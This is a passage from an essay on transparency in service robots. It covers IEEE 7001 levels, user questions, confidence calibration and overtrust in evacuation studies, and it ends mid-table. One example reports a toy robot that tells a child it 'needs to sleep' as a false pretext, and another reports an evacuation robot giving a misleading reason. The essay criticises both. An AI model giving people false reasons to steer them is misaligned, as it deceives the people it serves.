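- accident investigators, who need a record of what happened and, ideally, of the robot's decisions; and
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who use all of this, as well as evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and ethical risk.

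The five groups do not include repair engineers, despite Winfield's example. The drafters treat people who design, build, operate and maintain systems as users of the standard, who apply it for the benefit of those groups. But a hospital engineer repairing another company's robot also depends on its maker for information, and might have to use the log meant for investigators.

For each group, the standard defines five levels of transparency, and level 0 means none. To assess a system, someone checks whether it has the feature each level requires. These are the levels for two of the groups, shortened and for robots only.

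| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
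| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

The draft did not define the fifth end-user level, so the description here comes from *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). The draft's investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3, but a robot can meet a higher end-user level without meeting the lower ones. For example, a robot that answers "why" questions might have no manual.

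In 2021 the standard's drafters considered levels 3 and 4 for end users to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today a language model can produce a fluent answer to either kind of question, so a robot may easily seem to reach those levels. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system includes no check that an explanation gives the system's actual reasons, even though the definition of transparency requires honesty.

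### A toy bear and a hospital cleaner

*IEEE P7001* applies the levels to two imaginary products. It uses them to assess the existing design of RoboTED, a Wi-Fi teddy bear that talks with the help of a chatbot, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and moves on motorised limbs. In the second example, a company called nextVac uses the levels to write a specification for a hospital and care home vacuum cleaner before designing it.

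| Group | RoboTED | nextVac cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

An ethical risk assessment of RoboTED, following British Standard BS 8611, identified several dangers. A child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares about them, and both child and parents might overtrust it. Hackers might gain access to the bear, and without a data log nobody could investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added a log. The bear also comes with a manual that warns parents of the risks and an interactive guide for parents and children.

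The bear reaches only level 1 for bystanders, by announcing that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes from sleep mode. A friend who comes to play an hour later will not hear the announcement and may not realise that the eyes are cameras. Robohub's *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment* also describes a new function prompted by the risk assessment, with the example "RoboTed needs to sleep now", which presumably gets the child to take a break. This may well work, but the reason is false, and "playtime is over" would be more honest.

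The nextVac cleaner provides more for bystanders, because it shows where its sensors are and the company publishes what data it stores and why. It does not answer users' questions. The drafters reason that the cleaner has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The robots in the Danish hospital basement also had few behaviours, but the staff could not tell why one had stopped, and a light that only meant "stopped" would not have helped them. The cleaner would need different signals for different causes, or a way to answer "why". The drafters do recommend that companies justify leaving out higher levels, which at least lets a hospital challenge the reasoning before it buys the robot.

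A single overall score would hide such gaps. A system complies with the draft standard if it meets level 1 for just one group, so a robot sold with an adequate manual would comply even if it recorded nothing for an accident investigator. The drafters warn that it would be misleading to say only that a system is compliant.

An average would be no better. The nextVac cleaner's highest levels in each row are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 2.8. A robot with levels 3, 0, 3, 4 and 4 has the same average, but a visitor might not even be able to tell that it is autonomous. Averaging the levels also makes little sense because level 3 is an answer to a question for an end user but a type of log for an investigator. Winikoff and colleagues describe a real example of such unevenness, a mobile robot that serves coffee. It keeps a reliable log of what it did and why, but its developers have to construct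 explanations from the log by hand, so the robot is transparent to them but much less so to a customer.

The drafters recommend choosing levels by assessing the risks of each product. In 2023, McGinn, Scott and colleagues applied the BS 8611 method to a real type of machine in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, although that is not the same as assessing its transparency levels. For the 2024 data set *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, researchers designed one version of an interaction with a robot to follow IEEE 7001-2021's requirements for non-expert users and bystanders. In that version, they gave people more information, added gestures to the robot's speech and put up signs in the room. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes CertifAIEd, a certification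 programme that covers transparency among other topics. It is harder to find a manufacturer that has published its robot's level for each of the five groups, so there is little evidence yet that the standard has changed robots on sale.

### What people want to ask a robot

The end-user levels are based on the assumption that people mostly want to ask "why" and "what if". *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by asking 100 people online what they would want to know from a household robot. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing jobs such as folding clothes or cooking, and read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote four questions about each scene and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them. After discarding commands and unclear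 entries, the researchers had 1,893 questions, which they sorted into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 questions and matched the original sorting on 79%.

The largest category of questions (21.4%) was about details of the task, such as "Did you power off the washing machine?" Questions about the robot's abilities came next (12.6%), followed by requests for it to assess its own work (10.7%). "Why" questions made up only 9.8%.

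People valued questions about potential problems most, although these were not the most common questions. They scored 4.01 out of 5 after adjusting for differences between participants and scenes, and included "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" and questions about how the robot makes sure it does a job correctly. "Why" questions scored 3.58, the second-lowest score, just above questions about the robot's mental states, such as whether it enjoyed the task. Both scores are above the middle of the scale, so people did not regard "why" questions as unimportant.

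A robot could therefore reach level 4 of the standard without being able to answer the most common type of question. An owner who wants to know whether the washing machine is off doesn't need a reason or a hypothetical scenario. Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet has a separate box for factual questions like this one.

Novices asked somewhat different questions from more experienced participants. Novices, who rated their experience with robots at 1 to 3 out of 7, devoted 23.3% of their questions to details of the task, compared with 15.7% for participants who rated theirs at 4 or more. Novices also asked more about the state of the home (9.8% against 3.1%), while more experienced participants asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. Only 24 people were in the more experienced group and only four participants had ever programmed a robot, so the study provides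 little evidence about specialists such as the hospital engineer.

The situation affected people's questions more than their experience did. Questions about task details made up 36% of those asked after a written report but only 16% after a video, presumably because viewers had already seen the details. A fleet supervisor reading a list of completed trips is more like the report readers, and a nurse watching the robot is more like the video viewers. The same person may ask different questions in each situation.

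Participants rated only the questions they had written themselves, so the people who rated "what if" questions may have been the ones who cared most about them. Participants also saw each robot do a task only once and were not affected by the results. Wachowiak and colleagues expect people to ask different questions after repeated use.

What an end user needs to know may change as they gain experience with a robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a three-week study of a navigation robot for blind people, one participant noticed that the robot sometimes stopped, backed up a little and turned in different directions. By the second week she had worked out that it was looking for a way round an obstacle. An explanation that would have helped her in the first week might have been a nuisance in the third.

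### When one person has two roles

Sorting people into groups is harder when one person belongs to several. Suppose a patient in a wheelchair meets the delivery robot in the corridor while it is carrying that patient's medicines. Like any bystander, the patient needs to know whether the robot is about to move, but also wants to know whether the medicines will be late. The robot's screen can show everyone that it is about to move, but information about a named patient's medicines is private.

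The patient isn't quite an end user either, because the nurse called the robot and will unload it. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists people affected by an AI-assisted decision as a separate audience from the staff who use the system. An international technical specification, ISO/IEC (2025), also includes the "subjects" of an AI system among its stakeholders. The five groups in IEEE 7001 include no such category. A designer who works through those groups might provide for the nurse and the visitor but forget the patient, whom the delay affects most.

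Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and others in which people did not keep to one role, and sometimes thought about a system as someone in another role would. For this reason, their scoresheet does not sort its requirements by role, but an assessor must still identify who will use the explanations and for what. For the patient, designers could provide some information by location and some in answer to questions. Anyone near the robot would see where it is about to go, and the patient could ask about the medicines at the bedside.

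### Explanations that adapt to the user

Some researchers propose that robots should work out what each person needs. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) distinguishes three ways to fit a robot's behaviour to people, and one robot may use all three. With customisation, the user chooses the settings, as when a nurse asks for short messages. With adaptation, the robot adjusts without modelling a particular individual, for instance by enlarging its text in a crowded corridor. With personalisation, the robot keeps and updates a lasting record of a particular person, so it might learn that this nurse always asks about the arrival time.

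Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, recommend fitting both the form and the detail of an explanation to the person. A child with a language disorder may do best with short sentences and pictures, but pictures would be useless to someone who cannot see them. They want designers to make these choices with users, and to train robots on smaller, fairer datasets that include people often missing from large ones.

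Doğan and colleagues also propose adapting explanations in layers. A robot that moves between many classrooms may never get to know each child, so it could start with explanations suited to a broad group, perhaps defined by age or accessibility needs, and refine them as it receives feedback. This is practical, but the first explanation a person hears depends on a generalisation about their group. For example, a retired engineer might get the explanation designed for older adults. They illustrate their recommendations with an imagined care robot and report no experiment showing that the recommendations help people understand a robot better.

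A robot's wrong guess about a person can end up in its explanation. For example, a robot might misread an autistic person's way of looking or speaking as discomfort and back away. If it then says "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable", it presents its mistake as a fact about the person. The explanation may still be faithful, since the robot did back away for that reason.

Suppose the delivery robot guesses people's roles from their clothes. If it mistakes an off-duty nurse for a visitor, the nurse gets too little information but can ask for more. If it mistakes a visitor in a blue tunic for a nurse, it may display a patient's name to a stranger. If 160 patients and visitors pass in a day and the robot mistakes only 5% of them for staff, eight people see information they should not. A guess may be good enough for choosing between simple and technical wording, but access to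 private information should depend on a badge or a login.

People also need a way to correct a robot's guesses about them. *HARMONI* (2026) presents a system that lets an assistive robot keep a separate profile and conversation history for each user. Its interface displays the updated profiles, so users could notice errors, but in a shared room other people could read the profiles too. The highest end-user level in IEEE 7001 requires explanations that adapt to the user's needs. A robot that reaches this level should still have a manual and answer "why" questions plainly, for people whose needs it has misjudged.

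### Privacy and security

Sometimes people should get less information than they would like. *IEEE P7001* notes that some explanations from RoboTED, a robot bear, might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. If a visiting friend asks the bear why it changed the subject, a truthful answer might disclose something the child told it in confidence.

A robot can sometimes protect privacy by changing how it delivers information. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a robot tutor moved critical feedback from speech to a display when a bystander was near. It told learners to look at the display but did not say that the bystander was the reason. All 20 learners who had this version reported that the robot looked around, but only 12 believed it had noticed the bystander. Six were unsure and two thought it had not. Saying "someone else is here" aloud would have explained the change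 but could have embarrassed the learner. The robot could explain its reason on the display instead.

Theodorou and colleagues point out that making a robot's sensor data retrievable for accident investigators also exposes it to hackers, and that companies or governments might use it to profile people. They want developers to secure the data and tell users clearly what the robot collects and why.

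The nextVac specification shows how difficult this can be. It requires level 3 for accident investigators but rules out recording any personal data. Because the levels are cumulative, the cleaner must also meet level 1, which requires a recording of its surroundings before and during an accident. In a hospital corridor, ordinary video would capture patients' faces. The company might record distances and outlines instead, but an investigator would then find it harder to establish who was there and what they did. If the company decided video was essential, it would have to drop its ban on recording personal data and limit who could watch the recordings and how long it kept them.

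Theodorou and colleagues argue that hiding how a system works does not make it secure, and that a live view of a robot's goals and actions can help people trace an attack as it happens. The standard's drafters note that secrecy is still often the first line of defence. In the hospital, the supervisor needs the live view to notice that a robot carrying medicines has left its route, but showing that view on a public screen would help a thief find the robot. Answers to "what would you do if…?" should also depend on who is asking. A visitor can safely learn that the robot will stop if somebody stands in front of it, but only staff should be able to ask what would make it unlock its drawers.

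## Showing how reliable a robot is

The nurse's message about the delivery robot included a success rate: at this hour, three deliveries in five arrive on time. A display could show any of these figures for reliability:

- the average success rate, which covers every run the robot has made, at all hours and in every corridor;
- the success rate in present conditions, which covers only runs like this one, such as those in a crowded corridor; or
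- the robot's confidence, which is its own estimate of the chance that this particular run will succeed.

All of them can be accurate at the same moment and still lead the nurse to different decisions.

### What better information saves

Suppose the robot makes 80% of its runs in quiet corridors, where 98% succeed, and 20% in crowded corridors, where 60% succeed. Its average success rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%. When a run fails, the nurse loses 10 minutes. Checking on the robot takes 1 minute and prevents that loss, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is more than 1 in 10.

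A nurse who knows only the average failure rate assumes a 9.6% chance of failure on every run. That is just under 1 in 10, so this nurse never checks, and loses an average of 0.096 × 10 = 0.96 minutes per run. A nurse who knows the rate for each condition doesn't check quiet runs, where the expected loss is only 0.2 minutes, but does check crowded runs, where it would be 4 minutes without a check. The average loss falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 minutes. Over 50 runs a day, that is 18 minutes instead of 48.

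Showing the robot's confidence in each run could save the nurse a few more checks. Suppose the robot detects a clear way through in half of the crowded runs and correctly estimates its chance of success at 95% in those runs and 25% in the rest. The nurse can then skip the check on the crowded runs with a clear way through.

| What the nurse knows | Runs the nurse checks | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
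| The average rate | None | 0.96 minutes |
| The rate in each condition | Crowded runs | 0.36 minutes |
| The rate in each condition, and the robot's confidence on crowded runs | Crowded runs with 25% confidence | 0.31 minutes |

Most of the benefit here comes from separating quiet corridors from crowded ones, which needs only a good log and no clever software.

The nurse still has to judge how bad a failure would be. If the robot is carrying blood for a transfusion, a failed run might be as bad as losing 100 minutes. A check is then worth making whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 100, as it is on the quiet runs.

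Someone also has to decide which past runs count as similar to this one. "Crowded" may cover both a few visitors and a row of parked beds, but a narrower category contains fewer runs. If 600 out of 1,000 crowded runs succeeded, the true success rate is probably between 57% and 63%. If 6 out of 10 runs past parked beds succeeded, the true rate could be between about 31% and 83%. A display that showed only "60%" in both cases would hide this difference in uncertainty.

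### Calibrated confidence

A robot's confidence can be calibrated, just as a person's trust can. Among the actions to which the robot gives confidence *p*, a share *p* should succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition as:

P(success | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

If the robot reports 80% confidence on 50 runs, about 40 of them should succeed. Nobody can check this on a single run, because a run either succeeds or fails. Engineers group runs with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that succeeded. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. For example, if the robot reports 90% confidence on 100 runs and 80 succeed, the gap is 10 points. If it reports 60% on another 100 and 60 succeed, the gap is 0,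 so the error across both groups is 5 points.

A confidence figure can have a low calibration error without being useful. If the robot reported 90.4% confidence before every run, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 90.4% of its runs succeed, but the nurse would learn nothing about which runs to check. The Brier score, one measure that reveals this problem, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. Always reporting 90.4% scores 0.087, while reporting 98% in quiet corridors and 60% in crowded ones scores 0.064, although both have a calibration error of zero.

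People's trust can have the same weakness. Lee and See call it poor resolution, meaning that a large change in what a machine can do produces only a small change in how much someone trusts it.

An overconfident robot can eliminate the time savings. If it reported 95% confidence on every crowded run, a nurse who trusted that figure would stop checking and again lose 0.96 minutes per run.

### Telling people about errors

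An accurate figure can help only if people act on it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports one of the earliest tests of how people use information about a machine's errors. In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. The students first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err.

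Explaining why the aid might err corrected students' undertrust in good aids, but it also made them rely on the aid more "even when the trust was unwarranted". Summaries that cite the study in favour of feedback, such as Theodorou and colleagues', leave out this second result, which is more important for anyone designing a display.

The explanation may have made the errors seem excusable without showing how often they happened. Users told that a robot "gets stuck when people crowd round it" would not know whether this happens once a month or every hour.

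Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied what happens when people learn a device's actual reliability rate. Their experiments simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is not working.

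The more often transponders fail, the less a missing reply suggests an enemy. Suppose a soldier meets equal numbers of friends and enemies, and no civilians. If 20% of the friends' transponders fail, about 17% of the people who do not reply are friends. If 40% fail, about 29% are.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the results for the Canadian defence research agency that ran the project. Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability themselves, but they trusted and relied on it appropriately when the researchers told them the true figure.

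The researchers used participants' shooting decisions, rather than what they said about their trust, to judge whether they relied on the device appropriately. They recorded how often each person shot enemies and friends, and used the two rates to work out how ready that person was to shoot. They then calculated the best level of readiness, given how common enemies were and the rewards and penalties for each outcome. Anyone who departed from that level was relying on the device too much or too little.

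In another experiment from the same project, people relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its reliability figure with the identification than when it showed the two separately. For the delivery robot, this suggests putting the success rate next to the expected arrival time rather than on a statistics page that the nurse has to open.

### Machine self-confidence

A robot in a new place has no track record there, so it has to estimate its chances of success. One method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, bases this estimate on how the robot has interpreted the task, the quality and validity of its model of the world, the outcomes it expects, and its past experience.

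Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested the part that deals with expected outcomes. Before each mission, a simulated robot produced a report in three steps:

1. It simulated the journey 100 times. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater.
2. It compared the results above a chosen threshold, here zero, with the results below it, taking into account their size as well as their number.
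3. It converted the comparison to a score between −1 and 1, and then to one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good".

Suppose 80 of the simulated journeys reach the goal with a score of about 70, and 20 end in a crater with a score of about −120. The good results add up to 5,600 points and the bad ones to 2,400, so the outlook is favourable. This result depends on the robot's model of the terrain. If the model leaves out a crater, all 100 simulated robots may drive safely across it, so the full method also assesses the model.

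In the experiment, 155 people recruited online guided the robot across a grid to a goal. They could see only the ground near the robot and the areas it had already explored. At any time they could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the mission. They lost 5 bonus points if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they abandoned the mission and 0.1 for each move they made themselves, so they had a reason to let the robot drive when they thought it would succeed. Everyone completed some missions without a report. On other missions, one group received the robot's real assessments and another received labels chosen at random.

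People had significantly fewer failures when they received real assessments than when they had no report. The effect was moderate, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. People also abandoned more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been missions they gave up. Giving up could still be sensible when they expected to fail.

Participants' trust ratings rose slightly with real assessments, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Trust rose by at least one standard deviation when the robot drove well. The assessments were meant to help people decide when to take over, not to raise trust, and people did drive more themselves when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence.

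The most worrying result, from the random labels, was that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A hospital therefore can't count on its staff to notice when a robot's confidence is wrong, so someone has to compare the reports with what happened afterwards.

### Robots that ask for help

The robot in that experiment reported its confidence once, before it set off. Conlon and colleagues point out that such a report can quickly go out of date on a longer task. Researchers have since worked on confidence estimates that update during the task, particularly for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

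Some of these models choose each movement from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options to get a confidence score, and tested the scores of four models in simulation. The score is an indirect measure of whether the task will succeed, because a high probability for the next movement does not guarantee success. For example, a robot may give a very high probability to closing its gripper when the gripper is around the wrong cup.

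They found two ways to improve the score. One was to reword the instruction, for example from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", and average the confidence across the wordings, which consistently reduced the calibration error. The other was to correct the confidence for each kind of movement separately, since the models were overconfident about some and underconfident about others. This correction requires a record of earlier attempts and whether they succeeded.

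Other models produce continuous movements and do not give probabilities for separate options. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence for these models by measuring how familiar the robot's situation is. It labels each moment in recordings of successful attempts with a random string of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the string from the moment's features. The best prediction for a situation that occurs *n* times is the average of its *n* labels. Because the labels are random, the average squared size of that prediction is 1/*n*. This is the score, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar situation. A situation that has occurred four times scores about 0.25, while one that has occurred 100 times scores about 0.01.

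The network also accounts for how far the task has progressed. An open gripper is normal before the robot picks up an object, but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted it. Finally, Huang and colleagues use a set of completed attempts, including failures, to convert the scores into probabilities of success.

The method assumes that the robot is more likely to succeed in situations that resemble earlier successes. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that learned by copying those successes, but it will not always hold. For example, a delivery robot might get through a newly painted corridor but get stuck at a familiar fire door.

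Huang and colleagues also used the confidence to decide when to hand a simulated task over to an expert. More tasks succeeded than when the expert never intervened, but an expert who took over at random moments would probably have helped too. A comparison with the same number of random handovers would show how much the timing mattered.

*INSIGHT* (2025), which has a similar purpose, uses a model's uncertainty over a series of movements to predict when the robot should ask for help. Zollo and Zemel describe a 2026 system by Yuan and others in which a separate program decides whether the robot should act, ask a question about its instructions or ask a person to help with the movement. The kind of help matters because a nurse who can easily answer "which ward?" may have no way to steer the robot round a bed.

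Asking too often would cancel out the benefit. In the corridor example, a robot that asked for a check whenever its confidence fell below 90% would ask only on crowded runs. If the hospital set the limit at 99%, the robot would ask on every run and the nurse would lose a full minute each time, which is worse than never checking.

These studies of vision-language-action models show whether a robot's confidence matches its results, but not whether people who see that confidence make better decisions.

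### Following a robot that has failed

People don't always rely less on a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later there was artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and the robot directed them to an exit. All 26 followed it.

In Georgia Tech's study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When the robot guided people badly, it took them into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice. In the emergency, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, although the door they had come in by had exit signs.

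The researchers also ran smaller trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter told people it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. In another, it directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some went where it pointed, and most did not take the safe way out through the entrance.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still be able to find the fire exits. Following it towards a dark, blocked room is much harder to defend. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority.

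*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment with physical robots. A smoke alarm surprised the participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Just over 95% followed the robot. The high rate in the first study was therefore not limited to one small group of students, although a high rate alone does not show overtrust.

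Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, found almost the opposite response to errors. Participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers that included a small ground robot. The researchers varied whether the robot made mistakes and how much of its reasoning it displayed. The robot always gave its reasons and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions (Army Research Laboratory, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, 2019).

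After seeing the robot make an error, people rated it as less reliable, even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in their own judgement of its reliability. Showing more of the robot's reasoning did not prevent this, and it increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither the extra reasoning nor the robot's reliability affected how well people did at a separate target-spotting task.

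Wright and colleagues asked observers at a screen for their opinions of a robot, and little depended on their answers, whereas Robinette and colleagues recorded what people did when there was smoke in the corridor. Someone may think poorly of a robot and still follow it if they believe they have to act quickly and can't think of anything better to do. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor guide to what people will do in an emergency.

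Neither experiment gave people a running success rate, so neither shows that one would not help. Wright and colleagues' results suggest one way it could. If a robot has completed 980 of its last 1,000 quiet runs and then fails once, its success rate falls from 98.0% to 97.9%. A nurse who has just seen the failure may lower their opinion of the robot far more than that, and the rate would show them how little has changed. If a new robot has completed 9 of 10 runs, one more failure lowers its rate from 90% to 82%, which is a better reason for concern.

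### How explanations can cause overtrust

A robot can also persuade people to rely on it without giving them any evidence. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) put people in a simulated office on a computer screen. A robot led each person to a meeting room by a roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. It asked people to follow it, with or without giving a reason.

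| What the robot gave as its reason | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| A request with no reason | 22% |
| "Because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "Because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "Because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The most persuasive reason was misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. People had also just watched the robot take a poor route, and the message gave no evidence that the robot would do better this time. Following the message did no harm because either exit would do, but the same message could have led people to a worse exit.

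The evidence is weaker for the empty reason, "because I am a robot". More people followed the robot with this message than with no message, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people who saw no message also came from an earlier experiment in the same simulated building, which makes the comparison less reliable. In a second test, a long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

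Explanations that increase reliance can still be helpful. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked people to avoid ship collisions in a simple simulation, with advice from an imperfect automated aid. When the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, people followed its advice more often and did better at the task.

Dzindolet and colleagues, Nayyar and colleagues, and Pharmer and colleagues all found that some explanations made people rely more on a machine. Whether this helped depended on how good the machine's advice was. An explanation of errors therefore needs to include how often they happen. "Crowds block its sensors, and 4 in 10 crowded runs fail" gives the nurse a reason to check the robot. Without the failure rate, the explanation might only make the robot's failures easier to forgive.

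### What a reliability display should contain

For the corridor robot, a useful display might read, "The corridor is crowded. The robot arrived on 60 of the last 100 runs like this one. You can ask the ward desk to check, which takes about 1 minute."

The success rate shown to the nurse is for the present conditions, because the robot's overall average would lead the nurse to skip every check. The display gives it as a count of successes out of total runs, so that the nurse can tell a long record from a short one. If the robot has no record in these conditions, it should display that instead of its average. The hospital should start a new count after a major software update, since earlier runs may no longer be a guide to the next one.

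The display should show the robot's own confidence only if someone has compared its earlier confidence figures with results in the same building. This check matters because people in Conlon and colleagues' study followed random labels too. If the robot passes, its confidence should replace the general figure during the run and change with the situation. A confidence figure is different from an alert that something abnormal has happened, because confidence can be low even when every part of the robot is working normally.

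People also need to see the display before they decide what to do, even if they have not asked for it. The robot should therefore send them a message when its chance of success is low enough to make a check worthwhile. The ward can set that threshold separately for cutlery and for blood.

People also need an alternative to relying on the robot. Conlon and colleagues' participants could take over the driving or abandon the mission, so a forecast of poor performance was useful to them. Wright and colleagues' participants could only watch and give ratings. A warning that a run will probably fail doesn't help a nurse who has nobody to call and no time to fetch the medicines.

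A percentage is probably the wrong way to tell someone in a smoky corridor how reliable a robot is. After the evacuation study, Robinette told R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". An evacuation robot that has lost its position could do this most clearly by lowering its arms, switching off its guiding lights and telling people to follow the exit signs. If it kept pointing while a screen on its chest showed 40%, many people would probably still go where it pointed.

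## Reporting unexpected behaviour

A nurse can use a success rate to judge how likely a run is to go wrong, but not to understand what is happening when the robot does something odd. Alerts about unexpected behaviour can provide that information, but they raise a new problem because a robot and its users often expect different things. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) point out that as robots become more autonomous, people can tell them what to do without saying how, which can lead to behaviour they did not expect.

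Suppose the delivery robot normally reaches the ward by lift 2. Today lift 2 is closed for repairs. The building's control system has sent the robot this information, so it takes a longer route to another lift. The nurse does not know about the repairs, and on the tablet the robot seems to be driving away from the ward.

### Two kinds of surprise

The robot's route planner predicted the detour and the nurse did not. Information theory offers a way to measure the difference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe the standard measure, called Shannon surprise, which depends only on how probable an event seemed beforehand:

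surprise = −log₂(predicted probability)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. Here "the robot's surprise" means only a number calculated from its predictions, not a feeling like a person's.

The robot had information about the repairs and gave the detour a probability of 0.9, so its surprise is 0.15 bits. The nurse would have given the detour a probability of 0.05, so the nurse's surprise is 4.3 bits. If the robot sends an alert only when its own surprise exceeds 4 bits, it won't report the detour, even though the nurse's surprise is above that limit.

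An event can surprise the robot, the nurse, both or neither.

| Event | Robot's surprise | Nurse's surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The robot pauses at the fire door, as it does on every run | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits |
| The robot makes a detour round the closed lift | 0.15 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Lunch trolleys block the corridor at noon, as they do every day, but the robot has no record of mealtimes | 4.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
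| A wheel jams in an empty corridor | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |

The robot's alarm works well for the jammed wheel. It also alerts the nurse to the trolleys, which the nurse already knew about, and doesn't go off for the detour. The trolley alert would be more useful to the engineer, who could add mealtimes to the robot's schedule.

Improbable events do not always puzzle people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each result is improbable, but nobody finds it surprising or learns anything from it. Similarly, if the robot picks at random from 20 free charging bays, each choice has a probability of 0.05 and a surprise of 4.3 bits, the same as the detour. One solution is to subtract the surprise of the most likely outcome. This gives zero for the charging bays but still about 4.2 bits for the detour, because the nurse was 95%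 sure that the robot would use lift 2.

Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is based on how much an event changes someone's beliefs. Suppose the nurse initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot is lost. A lost robot would go this way 60% of the time, and a working one about 2%. After seeing the detour, the nurse should put the chance that the robot is lost at about 60%. The message "lift 2 is closed" would have prevented this false conclusion, which the nurse reached through sound reasoning.

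### Who gets the blame

People who see a robot do something unexpected also decide whose fault it is. As *Helping or watching it happen* points out, they often can judge only from its visible behaviour, and small differences in that behaviour can change their judgement. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. People tended to think the robot had malfunctioned when it announced a different hand gesture from the one it had made, but thought it was cheating on purpose when it changed the gesture itself.

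*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on explanation and blame, which grew out of observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. The two-by-two experiment varied how autonomous the robot was and whether it explained its unexpected behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

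Later papers have reported the effect of explanations in contradictory ways.

| Account of what explanations did | Blame on the robot | Blame on other people |
|---|---|---|
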